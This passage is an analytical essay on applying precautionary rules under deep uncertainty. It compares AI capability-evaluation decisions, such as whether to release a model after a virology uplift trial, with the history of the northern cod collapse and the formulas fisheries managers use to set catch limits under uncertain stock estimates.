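Stephen Gardiner's repair, also from 2006, restricts precaution to cases in which it is reasonable to consider only the worst outcome. His rule, maximin, works like maxmin but compares outcomes without using probabilities at all. Gardiner would apply it only if four conditions hold:

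- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- All the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The model in the trial arguably meets three of these conditions. Forecasts of the resulting epidemic risk vary too widely for any single probability to be reliable, a deadly epidemic is unacceptable, and the trial makes it realistic that the model could give a dangerous level of help. Whether it meets the remaining condition, about gains, depends on the precaution. The rule does not support withholding a general-purpose model, because people would lose a great deal. It might support a filter that blocks detailed help with dangerous viruses, since they would lose much less. But the filter would also have to guarantee an acceptable minimum,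 which it can't do if users can get round it or switch to an equally capable model without one.

Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Nearly any sensible rule recommends a cheap precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe. Developers need help when the precaution is expensive or may fail, and Gardiner's rule doesn't cover those cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that a collection of practices from navigation captures them better.

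### Consistent and proportionate precautions

Steel's own version is meant to cover harder cases. Under it, decision-makers should first avoid any procedure that lets scientific uncertainty paralyse them. They then specify a harm, a level of knowledge and a precaution, much as in Manson's analysis. The precaution must also be proportionate, which Steel defines as consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the same version of the principle does not also recommend against it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

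To apply this, the developer first sets a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as harm. The developer then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that leads to consistent recommendations. Mere possibility is too weak a standard, because releasing the model could contribute to mass deaths and so could withholding it. A better standard is that a controlled trial has not ruled out a doubling of novices' ability to make a virus. This counts against unrestricted release but not against filtering virology questions, because no comparable trial suggests that filtering would cause deaths on the same scale.

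The filter, if it works, is then a more efficient precaution than withholding the whole model. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights, however, users could remove the filter, and keeping the weights private might be the least burdensome precaution left.

The principle is harder to apply to the hacking model. If there is good evidence both that releasing it would help attackers and that withholding it would leave defenders exposed, a version of the principle that counts both harms recommends against both options. Giving defenders the model first might pass the consistency test, because it reduces one danger without adding as much to the other. Steel's method is more useful than Gardiner's for an ambiguous result because it requires the developer to judge precautions by the same standard as the product.

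Steel's account still leaves a lot to judgement. Manson, who reviewed Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, complains that Steel never makes clear what counts as a catastrophe. He also worries about counting the same harm two or three times, because Steel wants caution in the science, in the choice of rule and in the rule itself.

Dangerous-capability evaluations carry the same risk. The trial's best estimate was 0.79. Using the upper end of the interval raises it to 2.62, and doubling that to allow for participants who made poor use of the models gives 5.2. The developer might then lower its threshold from 2 to 1.5. Each step may be reasonable, but if nobody keeps track of them, the final decision could be far more cautious than anyone intended.

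### When the probability is itself in doubt

A precautionary rule usually needs a probability above which it applies. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, argues that deep uncertainty undermines this threshold. Some philosophers propose protecting any AI system with a significant probability of being sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad. But any estimate of that probability would have a large margin of error, and people can't confidently apply the rule if they can't tell which side of the threshold a system is on.

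The trial shows that this argument applies beyond sentience. Suppose the developer will restrict the model if there is at least a 10% chance that it doubles novices' success. If the errors are roughly lognormal and the developer starts with no view about the effect, the main result implies a chance of about 6%. The team's later analysis, which combined all five tasks, implies a chance of about 14% that AI doubles success on a typical task. The two analyses measure slightly different things, but they come from the same experiment and lead to opposite decisions.

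Restricting anything whose safety is uncertain would avoid the use of probabilities, but it would still require a threshold for what counts as uncertain. McClelland considers a similar proposal, to avoid creating any AI that might be conscious, and finds that people also disagree about which cases are uncertain. Some confidently rule out consciousness in current language models and others do not. In the trial, the 95% interval includes a doubling, but an 80% interval from the same data would end at about 1.7 and exclude it.

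This is a serious problem for rules meant to avoid judgement, but thresholds can still be useful. If the true risk is close to the point where restriction becomes worthwhile, restricting and not restricting have similar expected losses, so a wrong choice does little damage. A wrong choice matters more when the true risk may be far from that point, as it may be when the interval is wide.

McClelland proposes asking whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious. An AI without such states cannot be sentient, and researchers may be able to investigate them without solving the problem of consciousness. McClelland would avoid building systems that have these states, while admitting that this could mean giving up some useful technology.

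Evaluators can similarly test for an ability that a dangerous task requires. A model that cannot interpret a simple laboratory protocol is unlikely to guide a novice through making a virus, even if estimates of its overall effect are very uncertain. This could clear many small models, but probably not the leading ones, given o3's result on the virology test. Passing does not show that a model is dangerous. McClelland reaches the same conclusion about sentience. His easier question helps to rule out precautions for some systems, but deciding which systems need them raises the same difficulties as before.

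### Waiting for evidence about AI

In AI policy, the same disagreement is largely about timing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

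Holden Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, emphasises that waiting is dangerous because a risk may already be too high by the time researchers understand it rigorously. He gives the example of a test of basic language understanding on which the best entrants in a 2016 competition barely beat chance. By 2019 AI systems had reached 90%, roughly the human level. If a government had relied on the 2016 result, that result would have been badly out of date within about three years.

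The delay matters more now because, at METR's recent doubling times, time horizons would become about 7 to 17 times longer during a year-long study, though the danger need not grow as fast. Karnofsky also accepts that it is inherently hard to regulate risks that do not yet exist, and says it is not clear how to proceed.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that demands for more evidence are not always neutral, since the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used them to delay regulation. They also argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. AI companies control much of the access that researchers need to study those risks, so a lack of published evidence may partly reflect a lack of access.

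This is a good argument against treating missing evidence as evidence of safety, but a weaker one for any particular restriction. Tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be harmful, but a fair comparison would also include products that caused alarm and turned out to be safe.

### Restriction or resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who doubted that extinction forecasts should guide policy, favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over policies that try to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce and that concentrating AI creates single points of failure.

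Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model safe by changing the model alone. A model that writes a persuasive email may have no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud in the message and its sender. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. These defences would also work against misuse of other developers' models.

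In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that governments should allow new technologies by default unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He thinks policies designed around worst cases prevent many of the best outcomes. This reverses the Wingspread burden of proof. The laboratory trial is not compelling evidence that AI helps novices, so Thierer's default would favour release, while the prohibitory version would favour withholding on the same evidence.

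Thierer's concern about lost benefits, which Sunstein also raises about precaution, applies most strongly to withholding a general-purpose model and less to a narrow filter. The case for resilience depends on how quickly defenders can act. A software company may be able to fix a flaw within days, but vaccinating a population takes much longer. A temporary restriction can support resilience by giving defenders time to prepare. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected stronger model safeguards and mandatory DNA screening to work well together, though the survey does not show which mattered more.

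### Rules that produce evidence

People who disagree about restriction often agree that governments should help to produce better evidence. Bommasani, Arora, Narayanan and colleagues argued for this in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), published in *Science*. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell likewise want the first goal of regulation to be finding and studying risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers three ways to produce such evidence: public transparency by developers, access for outside researchers, and reporting of adverse events.

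Transparency would let outsiders check, for example, how many different tasks a developer used to show that a model lacked an ability. Researcher access can expose errors that uncertainty intervals don't account for, such as the weak test set-up that made GPT-4 Turbo look almost unable to exploit buffer overflows.

Adverse-event reports are most useful for common harms. If a model would cause a catastrophe once every ten years on average, there is a 90% chance of seeing none in the first year, so a year without one is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Near misses are more informative. If they are 50 times as common as catastrophes, the chance of a year without a reported near miss is less than 1%, provided that companies notice and report them.

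Such rules need less evidence to justify than a ban does. Randall argues that the more likely a precaution is to generate new evidence, the lower its standard of proof should be. An unnecessary reporting rule wastes some staff time, and the reports help to show that it is unnecessary.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that companies have an incentive to study a product if they must show it is safe, but may deliberately avoid studying it if it is presumed safe until proven otherwise. A developer who is already free to release a model has little reason to pay for a trial with 940 novices.

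## The fisheries record: what happened when catch limits were cut late

Governments set catch limits every year for hundreds of fish stocks, even when nobody knows how many fish there are. Scientists can later check the estimates behind those limits, because the past size of a stock becomes clearer as boats catch its fish. In one of the most famous failures, Canada kept its limits for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador high through the 1980s and had to close the fishery in 1992.

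### How scientists estimate a fish stock

Scientists reconstruct a stock mainly from what boats have taken out of it. They follow each cohort, meaning the fish born in one year, and work backwards with an equation such as

N(t) = N(t+1) × e^M + C(t) × e^(M/2),

where N is the number of fish alive at the start of a year, C is the number caught during it, and M is the rate of natural death. Assessors usually assume a value for M, often 0.2, which means that about 18% of the fish would die each year without any fishing.

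The calculation has to start from the number of surviving fish in the latest year, which catch records don't contain. Scientists choose the number that best fits a separate index of abundance. This index may come from research vessels that trawl the same area every year, or from the commercial catch rate, the amount boats catch for a given effort.

Stock estimates are least certain for the most recent years. Leaving natural deaths aside, suppose boats have already caught 90 million fish from an old cohort, and scientists think 10 million remain. If only 5 million remain, the cohort began with 95 million fish, so the estimate of 100 million is about 5% too high. Now suppose boats have caught 10 million fish from a young cohort, and scientists think 90 million remain. If only half that number remain, the cohort began with 55 million fish, and the estimate of 100 million is 82% too high. Managers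 set limits for the current stock, so they depend on the estimates for young cohorts.

*Consistency of Some Northwest Atlantic Groundfish Stock Assessments* (Sinclair, Gascon and colleagues, 1990) repeated the assessments of seven stocks with the most recent years of data removed. Estimates for the last remaining year were 0.3 to 3.9 times those from the full data, with the middle half between 1.0 and 1.8. With three more years of data, half of the estimates for fish old enough to catch were within 10% of the full-data figure. More than three-quarters of the population estimates were above the later figure.

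### Northern cod before the collapse

Foreign trawlers took most of the record catch of about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. By 1978 the catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes. Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast in 1977 and kept fishing low so that the stock could rebuild. In 1983 its scientists thought the stock had reached the target, and they moved to a standard fishing rate that takes about a sixth of the catchable fish each year.

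*Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, describes the assessments from inside the government's fisheries department. Of the two indices of abundance, the research surveys always implied a smaller stock than the commercial catch rates did. The assessors usually chose a figure midway between the two because they saw no reason to trust one more than the other.

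The commercial catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet was becoming more efficient, which scientists recognised only later. Catch rates can also stay high while a stock shrinks if boats keep finding the schools that remain. When Sinclair and colleagues ran the cod assessment with each index separately, the commercial data gave fishing rates 40% to 70% below the later figures, while the surveys gave rates 30% to 40% too high for 1983 to 1985. For a known catch, the population is roughly inversely proportional to the fishing rate. The commercial data therefore implied a stock about 1.7 to 3.3 times too large, and the surveys implied one about 25% too small. A stock estimate midway between the two would still have been too high.

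In 1986 the research survey found far more cod than in the previous two years. The assessors discounted the two low results and gave weight to the high one, for plausible reasons. The bottom water in 1984 and 1985 was the coldest since the surveys began, which might have kept cod out of reach of the nets, and survey results for some lightly fished flatfish had also dropped in those years. The 1987 assessment put the stock of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes, enough for a catch of about 290,000 tonnes in 1988.

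By 1990 the same scientists thought that the stock in 1986 had been about 60% of their earlier estimate, or roughly 0.9 million tonnes. A more objective statistical method confirmed that the 1984 and 1985 surveys had been too low, but also showed that the 1986 survey had been much too high. Taking the planned tonnage from a stock 60% of the expected size means fishing about 1.7 times as hard as intended.

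### Advice, limits and the moratorium

The assessors realised in autumn 1988 that they had overestimated the stock, and a full year of data confirmed it a few months later. Fishing at the standard rate would now mean catching 125,000 tonnes in 1989. According to a parliamentary paper published by the Government of Canada, scientists said the limit, then 266,000 tonnes, would have to be halved to keep to that rate. The government set it at 235,000 tonnes, expecting the stock to stay the same size that year, and then at 199,262 tonnes for 1990. The limit fell by 25% in two years. Boats reported catching about 250,000 tonnes in 1989, twice what the standard rate allowed.

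CAFSAC, the committee of government scientists that assessed Canada's Atlantic stocks, offered a "50% rule" alongside its main forecast when it considered a stock large enough not to be of concern. Under this rule, fishing would move only halfway towards the standard rate. An overestimate of stock size could therefore both raise the recommended catch and make a gradual reduction seem safe.

The new figures were also easy to misread. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod* called the public belief that the stock had collapsed in the mid to late 1980s "erroneous", because scientists had lowered their estimates for the whole period of rebuilding. On that view, there had been no sudden collapse, because many of the fish in the earlier estimates had never existed. This was a reasonable description of the revision, but it did not justify continuing to fish at the old level, since the old limits had been based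 on those earlier estimates.

The government closed the fishery on 2 July 1992. The population had fallen by as much as 95% since the early 1960s, and 30,000 to 40,000 people lost their jobs, as the biologist Jeffrey Hutchings recounts in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries* (2022). The announcement predicted that the coastal fishery could reopen after two years, and a graph in the minister's press release showed the spawning stock growing about tenfold by 1994. Government scientists at a meeting in Ottawa strongly criticised this projection, which nobody had reviewed. They learned that it was too late to change the graph because it was already in the minister's briefing material.

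Cutting catches earlier might have preserved a large fishery. *High cod catches could have been sustained in Eastern Canada for decades* (2021) fitted a simple model to more than 500 years of catches and estimated that the cod stock could have supported about 200,000 tonnes a year if Canada had let it rebuild in the 1980s. That is about what the government allowed in 1990, so a few years of smaller catches might have allowed decades of large ones. The estimate assumes that the stock would have been as productive as it was in the past.

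### Overfishing or cold water

In its 1992 announcement, the department attributed the decline "primarily to ecological factors", especially the unusually cold conditions of 1991. Its scientific committee had acknowledged that nobody had quantified their effect.

Hutchings and Ransom Myers challenged this explanation in 1994. The surface water off St John's was unusually cold in 1991, but the water at depths of 50 to 175 metres was not. Longer records indicated that northern cod had lived through longer, colder periods between the mid-19th and early 20th centuries without any apparent collapse. The obvious difference in 1991 was that the stock was far smaller.

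Poor survival of young fish was another possible cause, and Baird and colleagues had blamed two weak cohorts for the decline after 1984. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman examined six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993. They found no difference between the cohorts that should have been spawning at the time of the collapse and earlier ones, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%. Their negative result is therefore much more informative than that of the 2025 laboratory trial with AI, which could easily have missed a doubling. In *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, the same researchers looked at 20 cod stocks and found very high fishing mortality in the years before the collapses.

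The evidence favours overfishing as the main cause of the collapse, but Hutchings accepts that cold water may have made it worse, since a small population is more vulnerable to a bad year than a large one. The role of the commercial catch data is less settled than many accounts suggest. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* warns that researchers have not validated all the supposed lessons of northern cod against the available data.

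### A slow recovery and a lower threshold

The two-year forecast was badly wrong. More than a decade after the closure, surveys by Canada's fisheries department, DFO, still found less than 2% of the 1980s biomass offshore. The stock began to grow around 2010 but has been roughly stable since 2017. Jake Rice, formerly the department's chief scientist, told Sustainable Fisheries UW, a website about fisheries science, that colder and fresher water from the Arctic had probably held the stock back. The environment may therefore explain more of the slow recovery than of the original collapse.

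Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a limit of 18,000 tonnes and raised it to 38,000 tonnes in 2025. Before the reopening, the department lowered its limit reference point, the stock size below which it expects serious harm. The old value came from average conditions in the 1980s, and the department's scientists considered it too high for current ocean conditions. Paul Regular, who leads the assessment, said the amount of cod had not changed, only the interpretation of it.

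The January 2025 assessment estimated the stock at 524,000 tonnes, about twice the new threshold, with a 99% probability of being above it. That probability does not account for uncertainty in the threshold itself. Rice said there were not enough data to set the threshold with complete confidence, though he was satisfied that the stock was well clear of danger.

Oceana Canada's *A2. Quality of Rebuilding Plans* (2024) criticised the department for shelving a rebuilding plan even though projections showed the cod declining towards the danger zone. Rebecca Schijns, a scientist at the same conservation group, called the 2025 increase a political choice. Supporters of the increase point out that scientists assess the stock every year, so the government can quickly reverse it. The 2025 limit is only about 7% of the estimated stock, less than half the share that the standard rate took in the 1980s.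 Canada is much more careful than it was then, but the safety of the decision depends partly on whether it was right to move the boundary of the danger zone.

### Whether scientific agreement comes too late

Nine months after the moratorium began, Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argued in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* that governments should not expect scientists to agree before a resource collapses. Researchers can't run controlled experiments on a whole ocean, and natural variation hides the effects of overfishing until they are severe. Finding the largest sustainable catch by trial and error requires overfishing first, and testing a lower catch means giving up income with no guarantee of a later gain.

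Even after a fishery collapses, scientists may not agree on the cause. When Californian scientists recommended a sardine quota, the industry found other scientists who said it was virtually impossible to overfish such a species. The fishery collapsed, and researchers were still arguing about the cause in 1993. They also disagreed about why the Peruvian anchoveta catch had fallen from 10 million tonnes to almost nothing within a few years.

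Ludwig and colleagues also describe a ratchet. Good years encourage people to buy boats and build processing plants. When catches fall, so many jobs and investments depend on the industry that governments subsidise it instead of letting it shrink. The researchers advise governments to act before scientists agree, and to prefer measures that are reversible, informative and work reasonably well under several hypotheses.

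Robert Costanza, an ecological economist, endorsed all of Ludwig and colleagues' principles with one quibble in *Developing Ecological Research That Is Relevant for Achieving Sustainability* (1993). A stronger reply is that management can improve. In *Coping with uncertainty in ecological advice*, Harwood and Stokes agreed that fisheries had dealt poorly with uncertainty, but noted that most authorities had since committed to a precautionary approach. Ludwig and colleagues themselves mention Pacific salmon in Alaska, where letting more fish spawn, along with favourable ocean conditions, led to record catches. Hilborn later co-wrote a study reporting that many intensively managed stocks were recovering.

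Agreement among scientists is not enough to change policy. The international body that advises Britain on fishing has recommended a zero catch of Celtic Sea cod since at least 2020. Inside Climate News' *Despite Decades of Warnings, British Fish Stocks Are Collapsing* (2026) reports that the government still allowed more than 640 tons of accidental catch that year, from a population that scientists projected at less than 590 tons.

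### Estimates for 230 fisheries, checked later

A single collapse can't show whether assessments are usually too optimistic. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) compared old estimates of depletion with the latest estimates for the same years. Depletion is the size of a stock as a share of its historical maximum. The study covered 230 stocks, with an average of 47 years of estimates for each.

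The original figures were too high for 152 stocks (66%) and too low for 77 (33%). On average they were 11.5% too high, but in 17% of the assessments the original figure was more than 1.5 times the later one, and in 8.5% it was more than double.

The worst overestimates were for the most depleted stocks. On average, 14 more years of data halved the estimate for a stock at a tenth of its maximum size and raised it by 23% for a stock at its maximum. Many depleted stocks also showed "phantom recoveries", in which an assessment reported recent growth that later assessments removed. These occur because the newest estimate is inflated and the earlier ones are not, so a flat population appears to be rising. Correcting all the estimates for the errors found in the past would increase the number of stocks below a tenth of their maximum size from 13 to 24.

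Steven Cadrin, a marine scientist who has worked on stock assessments for decades, called the findings "invalid" in a news report reposted by Saving Seafood (2024). He objected that the latest assessments, which the study uses as its benchmark, may be just as wrong as the old ones. The calculation method partly answers this objection, because the estimated size of an old cohort depends much less on guesses about survivors. But a wrong assumption about natural deaths can distort the estimates for every year, and Sinclair and colleagues had warned in 1990 that the most consistent analysis need not be the true one. The collapse of northern cod supports the lower estimates for that stock.

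The contrast between depleted and healthy stocks may also be exaggerated because the study sorts stocks by their latest estimates. If both old and new estimates contain random errors, a stock whose latest estimate is low by chance will tend to have had a higher one before. Chance alone would then make depleted stocks look overestimated and healthy ones underestimated. Edgar and colleagues found similar results when they identified the depleted stocks five years earlier in the series, but errors in nearby years are often correlated, so this check does not rule out the problem. Random error would not explain why two-thirds of all the stocks had been overestimated.

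Hilborn made a different criticism, that many managers already look for and correct such patterns. Pew's *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025), which summarises the study and quotes three of its authors, acknowledges that scientists disagree on how common the bias is. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018) had separately found widespread overestimates in the region they studied but could not identify the cause.

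### An interval in the wrong place

An interval can be too narrow or centred on the wrong value. For Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska, the estimate for a given year changed by a factor of 1.49 between consecutive assessments, far more than the stated intervals allowed. The average across all 230 stocks was 1.40. Edgar and colleagues explain that published intervals usually cover random variation within a chosen model but often leave out the larger uncertainty about which model and assumptions to use.

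Using the lower end of an interval gives limited protection when the whole interval is too high. Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, recommend using the lower confidence limit instead of the central estimate when a model is in strong doubt. Suppose the 1987 cod assessment had carried an interval of 20% either side of 1.5 million tonnes. Its lower end would have been 1.2 million, still a third above the later estimate of 0.9 million. Scaling the catch to that lower end would have given 232,000 tonnes, but the later estimate justified only about 174,000. More commercial data of the same kind would have narrowed the interval without correcting the overestimate.

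### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI evaluations have the same weakness. GPT-4 Turbo's first score on software flaws, for example, was misleadingly low. But developers cannot use the fisheries evidence to decide whether to adjust an estimate up or down, because weak test set-ups understate a model's abilities and tidy tasks can overstate them. They also cannot assume that the error in an AI evaluation is as large as the error in fisheries.

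A developer could check its evaluations in the same way by keeping its old models, retesting them with each new set of tools, and recording how far the original scores were from the later ones. After several models, it would have a rough measure of its own bias. Any correction based on this would remain uncertain because models and tests both change quickly, and because the later test may also miss something.

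Fisheries scientists have decades of data on many similar stocks, and biology limits how fast a population can grow. Hutchings could therefore tell that the tenfold recovery forecast for northern cod was implausible. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how fast AI abilities can grow, and we have no set of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they occur. The fisheries record is better evidence about how institutions handle uncertain estimates than about how likely an AI disaster is.

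Lowering a catch limit immediately reduces the income of fishing companies and their workers, just as withholding a model immediately reduces a developer's revenue. In both cases, the benefits of restraint are uncertain and mostly come later. The people facing restrictions also supply much of the evidence. Northern cod assessments relied on catch rates from the fleet, and AI developers run many of their own tests. However, an AI developer may have less reason for restraint than the cod industry had, because a fishing industry that destroys its stock loses its own future income, whereas much of the harm from a misused model would fall on outsiders.

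Northern cod is also a case people remember because it went wrong. Edgar and colleagues found that assessments had underestimated a third of the stocks, and limits based on those estimates may have needlessly cost fishing communities income. A government that responded to the cod collapse by halving every catch limit would have set limits too low far more often.

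## Fishing rules that tighten as uncertainty grows

In the 1980s Canada set its cod catch limits by applying a standard fishing rate to its best estimate of the stock, so the limits would have been the same if that estimate had been twice as uncertain. The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement instead requires states to be more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate, and guidelines from the same year by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) explain what this means for scientists.

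The National Research Council's *Improving Fish Stock Assessments* (1998) reprints part of the FAO guidelines. Under these guidelines, scientists should list the plausible explanations of their data, including the possibility that commercial catch rates do not follow abundance, and work out the result of each management option under each explanation. If they can't assign probabilities, they can compare worst cases, as in maxmin. They should also check whether their surveys could detect a harmful trend, and managers should be cautious if the surveys probably could not. By that standard, the 2025 laboratory trial with AI gives little reason to be less cautious, because it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

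The guidelines did not say how much lower a catch limit should be. Fisheries agencies later wrote formulas that did.

### A margin above the danger line

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments around the North Atlantic, sets a limit called Blim for many stocks. Below it, the stock is at high risk of producing fewer young fish. ICES then adds a higher line, Bpa:

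Bpa = Blim × e^(1.645σ).

Here σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the stock estimate, so a σ of 0.2 means a typical error of about 20%. Only 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. If the estimate is above Bpa, scientists can therefore be at least 95% sure that the stock is above Blim, as Magnusson explains in the software documentation page *Bpa*. This confidence level accounts only for the estimation error included in σ.

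With a Blim of 100,000 tonnes, Bpa is about 139,000 tonnes at a σ of 0.2 and 193,000 at a σ of 0.4. For blue whiting in the north-east Atlantic, ICES (2022) used a Blim of 1.5 million tonnes and a σ of 0.246, which gives a Bpa of 2.25 million.

For most stocks, Bpa is also the trigger for reducing fishing (Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues, 2022, *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF1)*). Below the trigger, the standard advice lowers the fishing rate in proportion to the size of the stock. Suppose scientists estimate a stock at 150,000 tonnes and Blim is 100,000 tonnes. Boats can fish at the full rate if σ is 0.2, but at only 78% of it if σ is 0.4.

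This resembles the rule of restricting an AI model unless its whole interval lies on the safe side of the line, except that ICES advises a gradual reduction in catch instead of a ban. Governments can ignore that advice. Norway's Institute of Marine Research (2025) reported that Northeast Arctic cod was below Bpa but above Blim, and that the 2025 quota was higher than scientists had advised.

### Choosing a probability of overfishing

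In 2006 the United States began to require annual catch limits that prevent overfishing, which is fishing at a higher rate than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch. Shertzer, Prager and Williams (2008), in *A probability-based approach to setting annual catch levels*, wrote that it is arguably impossible to fish without any risk of overfishing. They proposed that managers choose an acceptable probability of overfishing, called P*, and use it to set the catch.

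Their method simulates thousands of versions of a stock, varying its size and age structure to reflect uncertainty about the real one. An analyst applies a trial catch to every version, calculates the share of versions in which it would cause overfishing, and adjusts the catch until that share equals P*. The simulation then advances a year and the process repeats. Shertzer and colleagues tried the method on gag, a grouper found off the south-eastern United States, using 10,000 versions of the stock.

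If the errors are lognormal, a simpler formula is enough:

catch limit = overfishing limit × e^(zσ).

The overfishing limit is the best estimate of the catch at which overfishing begins, and z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability P*. When P* is 0.40, z is −0.253. Ralston, Punt and colleagues calculated in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (2011) that, at this P*, the catch limit is 91% of the overfishing limit if σ is 0.36 and 83% if σ is 0.72. When P* is 0.5, z is zero, so the width of the interval doesn't affect the catch limit.

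The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fisheries off the US west coast, adopted this rule for 2011 and chose a P* of 0.45 for its best-known stocks, which reduced the catch from those stocks by only 4%. Shertzer and colleagues had tested lower values, from 0.05 to 0.30. If years are independent, a P* of 0.10 gives a 41% chance of overfishing at least once in five years, and a P* of 0.45 gives a 95% chance. A P* that high is tolerable only because one year of slight overfishing usually does little lasting damage.

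Some managers demand more confidence when a stock is in greater danger. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2015) used a lower P* for smaller stocks and for species more vulnerable to overfishing. This resembles Hill's proposal to rely on wider ranges of probability when more is at stake.

A fixed P* controls how often overfishing happens but not how severe it is. As *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* points out, P* alone does not describe all the risks of a rule. At a P* of 0.40, there is a 5% chance that the permitted catch is at least twice the true overfishing limit when σ is 0.5, and at least 16 times the limit when σ is 2. The rule reduces the catch as uncertainty grows, but not by enough to stop the worst overfishing from becoming more severe.

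### Where σ comes from

Ralston and colleagues wanted σ to cover errors in the assessment models as well as random variation. They collected 81 assessments of 17 west coast stocks and measured how much successive assessments of the same stock disagreed about the same years.

Errors reported within single assessments averaged 18%, while the variation between assessments was 37%, or a σ of 0.36. Pacific whiting was one of the best-studied stocks, but estimates of its 1985 spawning stock ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes across 15 assessments. The latest assessment of shortspine thornyhead reported an error of 9%, the joint lowest of the 17 stocks, yet its successive assessments varied the most.

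When data are scarce, scientists often fix more of the model's inputs at assumed values, which can make estimates for a poorly understood stock look more certain than those for a well-understood one. The council therefore doubled σ for stocks with moderate data and quadrupled it for stocks with poor data. It chose those multiples by judgement, since the 81 assessments all concerned data-rich stocks.

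The 37% was a lower bound, because it left out errors in forecasts and in the sustainable fishing rate. *Estimating among assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019) recommended comparing projected overfishing limits, since comparing only past stock sizes could understate the uncertainty. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) then raised σ for data-rich stocks from 0.36 to 0.50 and kept σ for other stocks at the same multiples of the data-rich value. The 91% and 83% in the earlier example would now be about 88% and 78%.

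The committee also made σ grow with the age of the evidence. For stocks with rich or moderate data, σ rises by 7.5% of its starting value each year until scientists complete a new assessment. Adding only the latest catch figures does not reset it. The table shows the resulting reductions from the overfishing limit.

| Data on the stock | Starting σ | P* 0.45, year 1 | P* 0.45, year 10 | P* 0.40, year 1 | P* 0.40, year 10 |
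|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.5 | 6.1% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| Moderate | 1.0 | 11.8% | 19.0% | 22.4% | 34.6% |
| Poor | 2.0 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 39.8% | 39.8% |

The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Agenda Item D.5.a NMFS Report 1* (2019) noted that the change would reduce catches most for stocks that scientists know little about or rarely assess.

### The limit on marine mammal deaths

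Fishing gear also kills whales, dolphins and seals. Since 1994, US law has limited the number of deaths that people may cause in each population. Taylor, Scott and colleagues (2003), in *Suggested Guidelines for Recovery Factors for Endangered Marine Mammals*, give the formula:

limit = minimum population × ½ × maximum growth rate × recovery factor.

The minimum population is the 20th percentile of the estimate, so the true population has about an 80% chance of exceeding it. For an estimate of 1,000 animals, the minimum is about 846 if the coefficient of variation (the standard error divided by the estimate) is 0.2, and 553 if it is 0.8. With a recovery factor of 0.5 and a growth rate of 4%, the usual assumption for whales and dolphins, the limit is about 8.5 deaths a year in the first case and 5.5 in the second.

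Wade chose the 20th percentile by simulation in *Calculating limits to the allowable human-caused mortality of cetaceans and pinnipeds* (1998). In at least 95% of simulations, populations that started at their most productive size had to be at least that large after 20 years, and those that started at 30% of the number their habitat could support had to recover to the most productive size within 100 years. The 20th percentile met both criteria when the survey data were unbiased. When Wade added plausible biases, meeting them also required a recovery factor of 0.5.

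The percentile lowers the limit when the interval is wide. The recovery factor, which defaults to 0.1 for endangered species, protects against an interval that is in the wrong place. Northern cod needed that protection.

The choice of percentile matters as much as the width of the interval. The table gives the share of the best estimate that remains at four percentiles. ICES in effect compares the 5th percentile of its stock estimate with Blim. Ralston and colleagues report that the International Whaling Commission's procedure for baleen whales sets catches close to the 40th percentile. The Pacific council uses the 45th for its best-known stocks.

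| Percentile | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 72% | 52% | 27% |
| 20th | 85% | 71% | 51% |
| 40th | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 45th | 98% | 95% | 90% |

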